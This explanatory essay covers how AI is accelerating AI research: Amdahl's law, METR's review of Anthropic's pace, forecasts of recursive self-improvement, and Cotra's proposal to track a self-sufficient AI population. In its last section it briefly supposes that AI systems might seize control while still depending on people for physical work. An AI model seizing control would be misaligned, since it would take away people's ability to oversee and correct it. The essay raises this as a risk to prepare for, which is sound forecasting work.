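The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster research goes, because the slowest parts hold back the rest. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to plan faster machines, gives the size of the effect:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. These examples assume that people do tasks one after another and that the remaining work takes as long as before.

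| Share of the work affected | How much faster that part becomes | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | Takes no time at all | 1.35 times |
| 90% | 2.25 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 12 times | 5.7 times |
| 90% | Takes no time at all | 10 times |

The figure of 12 comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that people are bad at such judgements.

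METR had better evidence for its November report that Anthropic's pace had doubled. From August to October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Zvi quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that progress on well-specified tasks had become about 2 times as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

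Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its pace, and the estimates it published with new models that autumn were at least 1.5 times and then 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that the public can't use. Someone looking only at released models could still have argued that there was a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change.

METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, so more hardware doesn't explain the acceleration. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

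METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR says that, because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what caused the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

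His reason is plausible, but it creates a problem for forecasters. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that almost all the evidence about automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release. As AI research becomes more automated, the details become more valuable, and companies may be less willing to publish them.

### Will faster research keep speeding up?

Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI designing its successors without human help, with each successor better at designing the next. Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts this less than a year away. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

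The published share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It will reach 90% around December 2027 if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but around February 2027 if it follows an S-shaped curve through 1% and 26%, as the spread of a new technology often does. People still supervise this work, so neither date is an estimate of when AI could do the research alone.

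Even without full automation, better AI can speed up research, which leads to still better AI. Suppose this feedback turns each improvement into a further improvement f times as large. The total from one initial improvement is then:

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − f), if f is less than 1

If f is 0.5, the total improvement is twice the initial one, and the feedback then fades. If f is 0.9, the total is ten times the initial improvement. If f is 1 or more, the total grows without limit until something else slows the process, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

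One doubling in the pace of research isn't enough to determine f. A company that has just started using capable AI agents could see its pace double once and then stay at the new level. A further doubling that took less time than the previous one, without faster growth in compute, would be much better evidence of strong feedback.

METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review and it is not confident in this conclusion. It also found that most of the speed-up came from AI helping people. McCandlish notes that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. It is more useful to watch whether AI learns to do this than to track the share of code it writes.

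### Machines that could survive without people

Cotra thinks "AGI" has become too vague to be a good target for forecasts. In January 2026 she proposed watching for a self-sufficient AI population instead. An AI population would be self-sufficient if it could keep running and copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, with the chips, robots, factories and power stations it already had.

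To pass this test, robots would have to repair power lines and replace worn-out chips, which means mining quartz, making silicon wafers and running some of the most complicated machines ever built. The AI systems would also have to solve new scientific problems as old supplies ran out. Cotra thinks such a population might exist by early 2031 and is more likely than not to exist by early 2036.

Her target has two advantages over most definitions of AGI. People who disagree about whether a chatbot has general intelligence can agree that it can't run a mine. Using her target also shows how far apart forecasts are, since Cotra expects many people who say AGI is already here to find her dates absurd.

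A self-sufficient machine population would almost certainly come too late to serve as a warning of AGI, though. AGI, as defined here, only has to do cognitive work. A self-sufficient population would need at least that much ability, plus enough robots and factories to replace human labour. Cotra thinks AI companies and their suppliers would automate within a couple of years of having the technology to do so. If automation took longer, AGI could be in use for many years before machines could survive without people.

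She doesn't recommend waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions, because AI systems might seize control while still depending on people for physical work. She also expects a confusing period in which AI does most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, but nobody knows whether the remaining people are essential. During that period, measures of partial progress would be more useful than the final test. For example, a company could measure how long a data centre keeps running with no staff on site, or what share of the repairs in a chip factory robots can do.
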